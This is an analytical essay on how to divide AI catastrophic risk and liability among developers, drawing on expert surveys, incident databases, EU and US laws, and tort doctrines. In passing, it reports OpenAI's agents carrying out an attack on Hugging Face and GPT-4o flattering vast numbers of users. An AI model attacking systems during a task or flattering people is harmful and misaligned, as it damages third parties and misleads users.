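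The risks are hard to group because the study's categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues explain that "dangerous capabilities" can cause harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, and that an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both that heading and the one for weapons. Expected harms from different risks can be added even if the events tend to happen together, but counting one catastrophe under two headings makes the total too large. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how likely a single event was to fall under several headings.

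The estimates may also be too high. The experts study AI risks and many volunteered, so they may be more worried than most people in the field. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030, though they used stricter definitions of catastrophe. Exaggerating every risk by the same factor wouldn't change the weights, because the factor cancels out when the analyst divides by the total. But different people rated each risk, so a particularly worried group of cybersecurity specialists could raise the weight of misuse relative to the other risks.

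Sampling error alone is large enough to affect the order. The 95 percent interval is 15.1 to 27.5 percent for weapons and cyberattacks and 12.0 to 21.6 percent for competition, so it is unclear which should have the larger weight.

The study can't provide the shares themselves because it treats developers of general-purpose AI as a group and names none individually. It finds that experts consider these developers, along with governments and regulators, the most responsible for addressing the risks. But its definition of responsibility combines who ought to act, who is able to act and who contributes to the harm.

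A new survey could fix some of this by asking experts to divide 100 points of expected harm directly among misuse, misalignment and structural risk, and giving them a rule for cases that fit more than one category. The answers would still be opinions, but they would be in the right units.

### What incident counts can and cannot show

Public databases record thousands of cases in which AI caused harm, and many entries name a company. If these records were complete, an analyst could apportion risk by each developer's share of incidents instead of by reach or capability.

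Incident counts differ on which company ranks first. Among the ten developers that appear most often in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, OpenAI is first with 14 percent of incidents and Meta second with 10 percent. An older count of companies that deployed AI systems, in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), has Tesla first with 39 incidents, followed by Facebook with 36, Google with 28, Amazon with 21 and OpenAI with 20. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combines three databases with 9,001 incidents up to September 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, appears most often in the combined data, followed by OpenAI.

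Some of the disagreement comes from timing and some from what counts as AI. These databases cover driver-assistance systems, search engines and social media as well as language models. A crash involving a Tesla on Autopilot, for example, is irrelevant to comparing developers of frontier models by either deployment reach or capability.

The more serious problem is that someone has to notice an incident before it can be recorded. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it, and then the database's maintainers must pick up the report and judge it to be in scope. The biases compound from one filter to the next and favour dramatic harm to individual consumers who speak English and complain publicly.

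Small differences at each filter can compound into a large one. Suppose an incident with a popular chatbot has an 80 percent chance of passing each of the six filters, and an incident with a model that its developer uses internally has a 50 percent chance. About 26 percent of the chatbot's incidents would reach the database, compared with 1.6 percent of the internal model's. If the two developers had the same number of real incidents, the chatbot's developer would appear to have about 17 times as many.

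News coverage is also a poor guide to severity. In August 2026, the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI* page listed 58 reports about a lawyer who submitted court cases that ChatGPT had invented, but only four about the attack on Hugging Face. In a simple count, each case is one incident. An analyst could weight incidents by severity, but would need a scale for comparing a false legal citation with a network intrusion. Comparing the levels in the Delphi study poses much the same problem.

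Misuse is especially hard to assign. Allmendinger and colleagues found 3,828 incidents involving malicious actors or misuse, and in 1,706 of them, or 45 percent, no company is named as having provided or deployed the AI system. A victim of a fake voice call usually can't tell which model produced the voice. If investigators can identify ChatGPT more easily than a model running on the criminal's own computer, OpenAI's share will be too large and the share given to makers of open-weight models will be too small.

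Companies rarely report incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with US securities filings and found that the companies involved had reported 33 of them. A harm inside a developer's own network, with no outside victim, might never become public.

These biases also make incident counts a bad test of whether reach is the right basis. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes an insurance system for AI agents, notes that incident reports rise when AI attracts more public attention, so reports can grow along with usage even if harm doesn't. OpenAI's incidents rose sharply in MIT's data in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. More people were using the product, but far more journalists were also writing about it, and the count doesn't distinguish between the two effects.

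Using the incident counts as weights to divide expected harm would be even worse, because it would ignore every kind of catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. About 43 percent of the 9,001 incidents fall under malicious actors and misuse, and 13 percent fall under failures of AI systems, a category broader than misalignment.

Incident data are more useful for a narrow comparison, such as how often two public chatbots give dangerous medical advice to English speakers. Incidents from both products would pass through similar filters, so comparing incidents per hour of use would give a rough ratio of the products' hazards for that harm.

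### How to test a ranking

Because the weights are so uncertain, an analyst should show how the results change under different assumptions. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) gives technical guidelines for indices that rank countries, which raise many of the same difficulties as ranking developers. Saisana and Tarantola (2002) warn that a poorly built index can mislead policymakers and that the simple picture an index gives invites simplistic conclusions. They recommend sensitivity analysis to test whether an index is robust.

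The simplest version tries every possible set of weights. In the invented example, if all combinations are equally likely, A comes first in about 68 percent of them and B in 32 percent. C never does. A's share ranges from 10 to 75 percent, B's from 20 to 65 and C's from 5 to 25. (The 68 percent describes the arithmetic and isn't the probability that A really has the largest share, because nobody thinks that all weights are equally plausible.)

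Changing one assumption at a time can miss a reversal in the ranking. Under the first set of weights, A has 57.5 percent of the risk and B has 32. If the weight of misalignment falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and structural risk takes up the difference, A still leads by 44.5 to 41. If instead A's share of misalignment risk is 65 percent and B's is 30, because A runs fewer agents than the analyst thought, A leads by 52.5 to 37. With both changes, however, B leads by 44 to 41.5. Analysts therefore need to vary the weights and shares together, by drawing many combinations from plausible ranges and recording the ranking each time.

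Those ranges should cover the choices that have made the most difference so far, including the measure of reach, how fast hazard rises with capability, how many attackers switch to a better model, and how many copies of withheld models each developer runs. Some of these are choices between methods and have no natural range of numbers. For those, the analyst can run the whole calculation once with each method and report which conclusions hold under all of them.

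Each developer's result should be reported as a range, together with the assumption that would change its rank. "A's share is between 32 and 58 percent, and A falls behind B if misalignment accounts for less than about 27 percent of expected harm" is more useful than "A's share is 57.5 percent", because a reader who disagrees with the weights can see whether the disagreement would change the ranking.

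For OpenAI and Anthropic, the measure of reach can affect the ranking more than the weights do. Suppose an analyst takes a weighted average of each company's share of the two companies' users and its share of capability, with capability scores converted so that hazard doubles every five points. OpenAI ranks first unless capability has more than about 92 percent of the weight, or 70 percent if hazard doubles every point. If the analyst uses revenue instead of users, Anthropic ranks first whatever the weights, because it leads in both revenue and capability, though its capability lead is within the margin of error.

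## Which basis laws and liability proposals use, and what each encourages

Current AI laws set a threshold and place heavier duties on every developer above it, rather than assigning each developer a percentage of the total risk. Courts and liability proposals do sometimes need to assign shares, because they have to divide a sum of money among several companies. Lawmakers and judges have based their rules on capability, reach or a mixture of the two, partly because the rules serve different purposes.

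### What a share is for

A supervisor has to act before harm occurs, and often before a model has any users. A rough test of which developers to supervise is good enough, because including a harmless developer wastes some effort, while missing a dangerous one could be disastrous. Compensation is paid after the harm, when developers' shares have to add up to the damages and it matters most whose models people were using at the time. A levy charges developers for harm they may cause in the future, so it should fall when a developer makes its models safer.

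Blame depends on what a developer could reasonably have done. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 US case in which the owner of a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of the duty of care, although going without one was common practice. A receiver would have cost little compared with the cargo lost. Similarly, Summit would deserve more blame than Harbour if Summit had taken no precautions and Harbour had taken every affordable one, even if Harbour accounted for most AI-generated fake audio and Summit for hardly any harm.

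These purposes lead to different answers even for a single event. OpenAI alone would pay any compensation for the July attack on Hugging Face, because nobody disputes that its agents carried it out. A supervisor would also want to examine every other developer running similarly capable agents. A levy should depend on how likely each developer is to cause another such attack.

Lawmakers can also pursue one purpose without the others. California's frontier AI law requires developers to report on catastrophic risks but does not make them liable for downstream harm, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

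### Capability in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with *systemic risk*. To have systemic risk, a model needs "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact. Kierans and colleagues list the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and market impact. The Act presumes a market impact once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A leading developer can easily reach that number. Anthropic served over 300,000 businesses worldwide in September 2025, so it would have met the test if one in 30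 of them were in the EU.

Even so, reach alone is probably not enough to give a model systemic risk under the Act. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, read the Act's definition as requiring a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, is significant, and can spread at scale through the products other companies build on the model. On this reading, an ordinary model with a million business users has no systemic risk in the legal sense. A very capable model might also have none, for example if its safeguards were nearly perfect.

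The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, also gives capability a larger role than reach. It lists being specific to high-impact capabilities as an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk. A separate list of "contributing" characteristics includes both "capability-dependent" and "reach-dependent", meaning that the risk increases with the model's capabilities or with its reach. The essential list does not name reach, but it includes a closely related characteristic, the ability to spread at scale.

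The Code takes a more balanced approach to what developers should examine. It lists the numbers of business users and end-users, including people who use the model through another product, as a possible source of risk. Developers must also consider models that they are only developing or using themselves, so a lack of customers does not exempt a withheld model.

A developer doesn't need independent outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The conditions don't mention user numbers, but the developer must have no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk has materially increased. A weaker model that is about to reach a hundred times as many people might or might not qualify, depending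 on how strictly the Commission interprets that last condition.

### Reach in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, regardless of how advanced their technology is. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027 OpenAI must begin to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, users' mental well-being and elections.

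ChatGPT had 159.1 million search users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold in the Digital Services Act (DSA). According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), these are only some of its users there, because many conversations don't involve a web search. The DSA covers search engines and platforms but has no category for chatbots. It is unsettled whether the law also covers the chat function, though Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to assess chat as a system related to search.

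Even a law based entirely on reach counts only the kinds of use that lawmakers had in mind. Claude has about 245 million monthly users worldwide, and would pass the threshold in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) only if more than 18 percent of them were in the EU and used a function that the DSA covers. The DSA would also miss most agents that companies run for internal work.

Thresholds based on reach also take effect late. A service passes 45 million users only after it has reached a large part of the population, whereas a model can pass 10²⁵ operations before anyone outside the company has used it. Vermeulen and Lemoine set out ways to designate ChatGPT three years before the Commission did so.

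### The dispute over the AI Act's test

Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, because models well behind the frontier can cause serious and widespread harm, such as image models that produce fake nudes. The Grok images on X support their argument, since producing them took no unusual capability. Research on financial crises, where the idea of systemic risk comes from, also focuses more on how institutions affect one another than on any single institution's properties.

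Hacker and colleagues also find the wording of the Act hard to apply. If a risk must be specific to the most advanced models, almost nothing qualifies, because older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation. They conclude that the most defensible reading counts a danger if it is much greater in the most advanced models than in older ones. But even a very high danger would then fall outside the definition if it were equally high in older models.

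The Act's definition also compares models with the most advanced ones. As better models appear, an older one may no longer match them and could lose its systemic-risk status, even though people use it exactly as before. GPT-4o, for example, was already behind OpenAI's best model when its flattery reached hundreds of millions of people.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter defend a narrow test in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies because the Act addresses risks specific to the frontier. They worry that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations will soon cover too many models, perhaps hundreds within a few years. They want the Commission to raise the threshold, use measures of capability, or give developers a quick way to contest the presumption.

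The case for focusing on a few developers is strongest for dangers such as biological weapons, where most models add little and a proper assessment takes scarce expertise. A regulator with few staff may do more good by examining ten companies closely than two hundred superficially. Hacker and colleagues partly accept this. They don't object to using computation, benchmark scores or company size to limit who faces the strictest duties, as long as lawmakers present the limit as a practical choice and don't imply that other models pose no systemic risk.

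The EU could reasonably keep both tests, since they catch different harms. Applying both is harder when a capable model is part of a large platform. The AI Act then generally presumes that the platform's assessment under the DSA is enough, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues argue that this presumption works only if the assessment considers the model and the platform together, since a recommendation algorithm can spread a model's errors to millions of people.

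### US state laws

California, New York and Illinois combine a capability test with a financial one. A *frontier developer* is a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. If its revenue in the previous calendar year exceeded $500 million, it is a *large frontier developer* and has further duties.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires every frontier developer to publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of the risk from models they use internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, through weapons assistance, certain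 crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or loss of control. Because the definition covers only single incidents, it excludes harms that build up over millions of conversations.

Illinois goes furthest. From January 2028, it will require large frontier developers to pay for an annual independent audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

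The revenue test mainly measures a company's size rather than its reach. It includes all the revenue of a company and its affiliates, so Google's advertising sales count in full. California's law describes the developers this test is meant to identify as "well-resourced". Revenue helps show which developers can afford an audit, but it is a poor guide to which ones most need it.

The table applies these laws to Harbour and Summit, with some further invented figures.

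| | Harbour | Summit |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | 8 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| Revenue in the previous year | $20 billion | $200 million |
| Monthly users in the EU | 100 million | a few thousand |
| Presumed high-impact under the AI Act | Yes | Yes |
| Strictest duties under the DSA | Yes | No |
| Lighter duties under the state laws | No | Yes |
| Full duties under the state laws | No | No |

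*Invented figures. The table assumes that the DSA treats Harbour's assistant as a search engine and that both developers offer their models in all these places.*

Neither company has the full duties under the state laws, although Harbour has the most users and Summit has the best model. Harbour falls outside the laws entirely because it used slightly less computation than their threshold. Summit would become a large developer only if its forty customers paid an average of more than $12.5 million each.

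Summit's exemption is the more worrying, because Summit has the strongest model but wouldn't have to report on the risks of using it internally. New York's law applies only to developers that make their models available in the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so it might not cover a company like Summit at all if the company offered its model to nobody. The law also leaves out companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models.

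An earlier version of New York's law would probably have included Summit. It covered developers that spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Training spending is a closer measure of capability than revenue, and it begins before a company makes any sales. Political pressure also affected California's threshold. A California State Assembly analysis lists the increase from $100 million to $500 million among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

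Using the previous year's revenue creates a further gap. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times its revenue a year earlier. A developer that earned $400 million one year and grew that fast would earn $5.6 billion the next while still having only the lighter duties.

California's legislature kept the law narrow to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models might pose catastrophic risks in future. Each year from 2027, a state department must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. These reviews could matter soon, because analysts expect the number of models above 10²⁶ operations to rise from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

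### Dividing compensation by market share

Normally, an injured person has to prove which company caused the injury. Many people whose mothers had taken DES, a synthetic hormone prescribed to prevent miscarriages, could not do this. About 300 companies had sold chemically identical versions of the drug, and pharmacists filled prescriptions with whatever they had in stock, according to LexPlug's *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co.*

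In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court introduced *market-share liability*, under which each manufacturer pays in proportion to its sales. New York's highest court adopted a version based on national market shares in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), when nearly 500 similar cases were pending in the state. Under that version, a company with 10 percent of national sales pays 10 percent of the damages in each case, even if it can prove that it didn't make the pills involved. Its liability is also *several*, so it never has to cover another company's portion. If a company with 20 percent of the market has gone bankrupt, the victim can't recover that 20 percent of the damages.

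The court accepted that national sales would not show who had caused the injuries in New York. It tied liability to the risk each company had created for the public at large, as LegalFly's *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* explains. This is very close to apportioning risk by reach, and it works because every pill had the same hazard.

The rule is much harder to apply to handguns. A friend shot Stephen Fox and permanently disabled him, and nobody ever found the gun. Fox and other plaintiffs argued that manufacturers' careless distribution had supplied an illegal market. A jury found three companies liable to Fox and his mother, whose damages came to $4 million. According to the New York Court of Appeals' *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001), the companies owed amounts in proportion to their shares of the national handgun market: $272,000 for Taurus, $241,000 for Beretta and $9,000 for American Arms.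 Together they owed only about 13 percent of the damages.

The Court of Appeals then rejected the claim on two grounds. It held that the manufacturers had no general duty to the public to control how others sold their guns, so they would have owed nothing even if the damages could have been divided perfectly. It also refused to divide liability by market share, because handguns are not interchangeable and the manufacturers had not all behaved in the same way, according to LexPlug's *Hamilton v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp*. A company that sold many guns through careful dealers might have created less risk than a smaller one that ignored obvious trafficking.

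AI models are more like handguns than DES because they differ in capability, safeguards and price, and their developers monitor customers in different ways. A court that followed *Hamilton* would probably refuse to divide damages among developers by number of users alone.

### Adjusting market share for danger

Rostron (2004), in *Beyond Market Share Liability*, thinks that courts give up too easily when products differ. If some are more dangerous than others, a court can adjust the market shares or use other data. He discusses test results for vaccines and experts' estimates of the relative danger of asbestos brake pads. (Rostron had worked for a gun-control organisation and represented parties in some of the gun cases he discusses.)

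In the misuse example, model C had 30 percent of the users but helped attackers least. Suppose fraud victims are owed $1 million and nobody knows which model each criminal used. C's developer would owe $300,000 if liability were divided by share of users, but about $167,000 if those shares were adjusted for attackers' success rates.

Rostron considers dividing liability for untraced gun injuries among manufacturers according to how many injuries investigators have traced to each. The same method could divide liability for AI inaccurately. Suppose criminals commit 500 frauds with Harbour's model and 500 with an open-weight model that runs on their own computers. Investigators can identify the model in half of the first group but only a tenth of the second, so they trace 250 frauds to Harbour and 50 to the open-weight model. Harbour would pay for 83 percent of the untraced frauds, although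 criminals used its model for only 36 percent of them.

Rostron also identifies cases where no method of division would help. If only one company's product has a defect, the others shouldn't pay for it, so OpenAI alone would be responsible for a fault like GPT-4o's flattery. Another case is when nobody knows how old the product was. Developers replace their models every few months, so a court that doesn't know when a scammer wrote a message can't tell which month's market shares or success rates to use.

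Unlike drug companies, AI developers often keep records of use. Anthropic, for example, could connect the 2025 espionage campaign to particular accounts. Where such records identify the model involved, a court can deal with its developer directly and doesn't need to divide liability by market share. Market-share liability might therefore be most useful for harm from open-weight models, but their developers usually have the least reliable usage figures.

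### Damages that no developer can pay

Even when the responsible developer is known, a victim may not receive full compensation because the damages exceed everything the developer owns. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the other frontier developers pay the remainder. The proposal is modeled on the funds through which US insurance companies cover a failed insurer's obligations.

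Each company would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which Friedman suggests estimating with a formula that includes computation, parameter count and revenue from AI products. He compares this to how the US agency that insures bank deposits sets its charges. If one developer caused $1 trillion of damage and could pay only $200 billion, two others with 30 and 10 percent of the industry's risk would cover the remaining $800 billion, paying $600 billion and $200 billion respectively.

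The formula combines both bases and shares their weaknesses. It uses computation and parameter count as rough signs of capability, and revenue as a measure of reach. Koessler and colleagues describe training computation as only loosely related to harm. Friedman warns that a rule with a fixed parameter threshold could soon miss dangerous models, because new designs may reach the same capabilities at smaller sizes. His formula is only a sketch and doesn't assign weights to the three inputs.

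None of the inputs reflects precautions either. Friedman wants safer companies to pay less, but a developer that halved its risk through better monitoring would pay the same under this formula. His list of inputs is not meant to be complete, so a regulator could add a measure of safeguards if it found a reliable one.

*Strict liability* is simpler because nobody has to calculate shares. The developer whose model caused the harm pays for it, whether or not it was careless. This gives the developer, which has the most control over the model, a direct reason to prevent harm, but that incentive stops growing once the damages exceed what the developer can pay.

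For example, a developer worth $200 billion might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing the $1 trillion disaster and be able to eliminate that risk for $300 million. The precaution is worth taking because the expected harm is $1 billion. But the developer's own expected loss is only $200 million, so on purely financial grounds it would do nothing. Under Friedman's plan, the other developers would bear the remaining $800 million of expected losses, which gives them a strong reason to demand the precaution or help pay for it.

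Sharing the losses could also make a developer less careful. Friedman's main answer is that the other developers would pay only after the responsible one had exhausted its own resources, so it would have no more to gain from recklessness than it does now. He also sees reasons not to bankrupt a developer close to an important safety breakthrough, and considers having the others start paying sooner in those cases. Doing so would weaken his answer, though he suggests that the others' payments could be loans that the responsible developer must repay.

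The industry may not have enough money to cover the worst disasters. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. At their third-quarter rates, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $108 billion a year, so a loss that large would equal nearly 150 years of their combined revenue. Shared liability could cover much more than one company can, but the public would still bear most of the cost of such disasters.

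The two approaches are compatible because Friedman's plan takes effect only after a court has decided who is liable, whether under strict liability or negligence. The plan doesn't help when nobody can identify the responsible developer, which is the problem market-share liability addresses.

US nuclear law makes a different compromise by limiting the industry's liability for an accident to the maximum insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues point out that this pays victims quickly but does nothing to limit the actual harm. A nuclear operator also remains liable for harm that third parties cause if its security was inadequate. A similar rule for AI would make Summit liable for attacks that use a copy of its model stolen because of inadequate security. Dividing the damages by number of users would charge Summit almost nothing, because people using a stolen copy aren't counted as its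 customers.

### Does a reach basis reward secrecy?

If a developer pays according to its number of users, it can avoid the charge by keeping a strong model to itself. Suppose a regulator collects $1 billion a year from Harbour and Summit in proportion to users. Summit, with 80,000 users, pays about $80,000. If it opened its model to 100 million people, it would pay about $91 million. Its 30,000 internal agents add nothing to the bill in either case.

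The incentive is probably weak, because the extra charge is only about 91 cents per user per year. A developer that earned even a few dollars from each user would still want to release the model. To change that decision, the charge would have to take most of the product's profit.

Developers have also withheld models without any such levy. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Withholding a model is therefore not always an attempt to avoid regulation. The incentive to withhold a model would grow if a developer gained more from using it than from selling it, for example because the model could do most of the work of building its successor.

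Charging a developer less for withholding a model is appropriate if attackers would otherwise use it, because restricting access reduces misuse. But a model kept inside the company can still cause harm if it is misaligned, so the charge should also cover internal copies, weighted by what they have permission to do. California already requires large frontier developers to report on the risks of internal use, and the EU's Code covers models that a developer uses only internally. California keeps its reports confidential, so a regulator could use them to set a charge, but outside analysts couldn't check the result.

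### Does a capability basis reward wide release of weaker models?

Under a capability basis, a developer pays nothing more for extra users. If hazard doubles every five points on Epoch's index and Harbour's best model is five points behind Summit's, Harbour pays a third of the $1 billion levy. It would pay the same $333 million with a million users or a billion. A developer could therefore stay slightly behind the frontier and spread its model as widely as possible.

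A capability basis encourages developers to offer weaker models. This could be a good result where the concern is biological weapons, because a model that can't help with one remains useless for that purpose however many people have it. But for flattery or bad medical advice, the number of users matters most, and a capability basis does nothing to discourage developers from adding users.

A developer would halve its weight by staying five points behind, which is about four months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. But it could lose customers who want the best model, which would offset some of the saving. Developers already have commercial reasons to give most people a weaker model, because it is cheaper to run, and the levy would add to those reasons.

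If the regulator counts only released models, Summit can keep its best model internal and release one only as good as Harbour's. Its bill then falls from about $667 million to $500 million, so the capability basis rewards secrecy too. Counting every model a developer holds removes this advantage, but the regulator needs to know that the withheld model exists and how good it is.

Thresholds produce sharper incentives, because a company that plans to use slightly more than 10²⁶ operations could stop just short and avoid the state laws. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so developers can't avoid its threshold by shifting computation to those later stages. They can still get more capability out of the same amount of computation, which they have strong commercial reasons to do anyway. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities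 would be harder to avoid in this way, but it might give developers a reason to make their models perform badly on the test.

### Paying less for being safer

A more serious weakness is that neither basis rewards safeguards. In the misuse example, model A's safeguards reduced an attacker's chance of success from 3 percent to 0.5 percent, but its developer would pay no less under either basis, because the model has the same users and underlying capability. The levy therefore gives the developer no reason to keep safeguards that cost money and annoy some customers.

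A charge on expected harm would be calculated by multiplying each model's use, including internal use, by its hazard after safeguards, so developers could reduce it by adding safeguards or restricting access. But developers hold most of the evidence about hazard and would save money by underestimating it. Independent tests would help, as long as the developer couldn't choose which results the regulator saw. Where no reliable estimate exists, the regulator could assume a high hazard and lower the charge when the developer provides good evidence, which would give developers a reason to share it.

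The regulator also has to decide whether to fix the total it collects or the rate it charges. If it always collects $1 billion and every developer halves its expected harm, each developer's share and bill stay the same. If it charges a fixed amount per unit of expected harm, every bill falls by half. A fixed total is useful for covering a known cost, such as a supervisor's budget, but a fixed rate gives the whole industry a reason to become safer.
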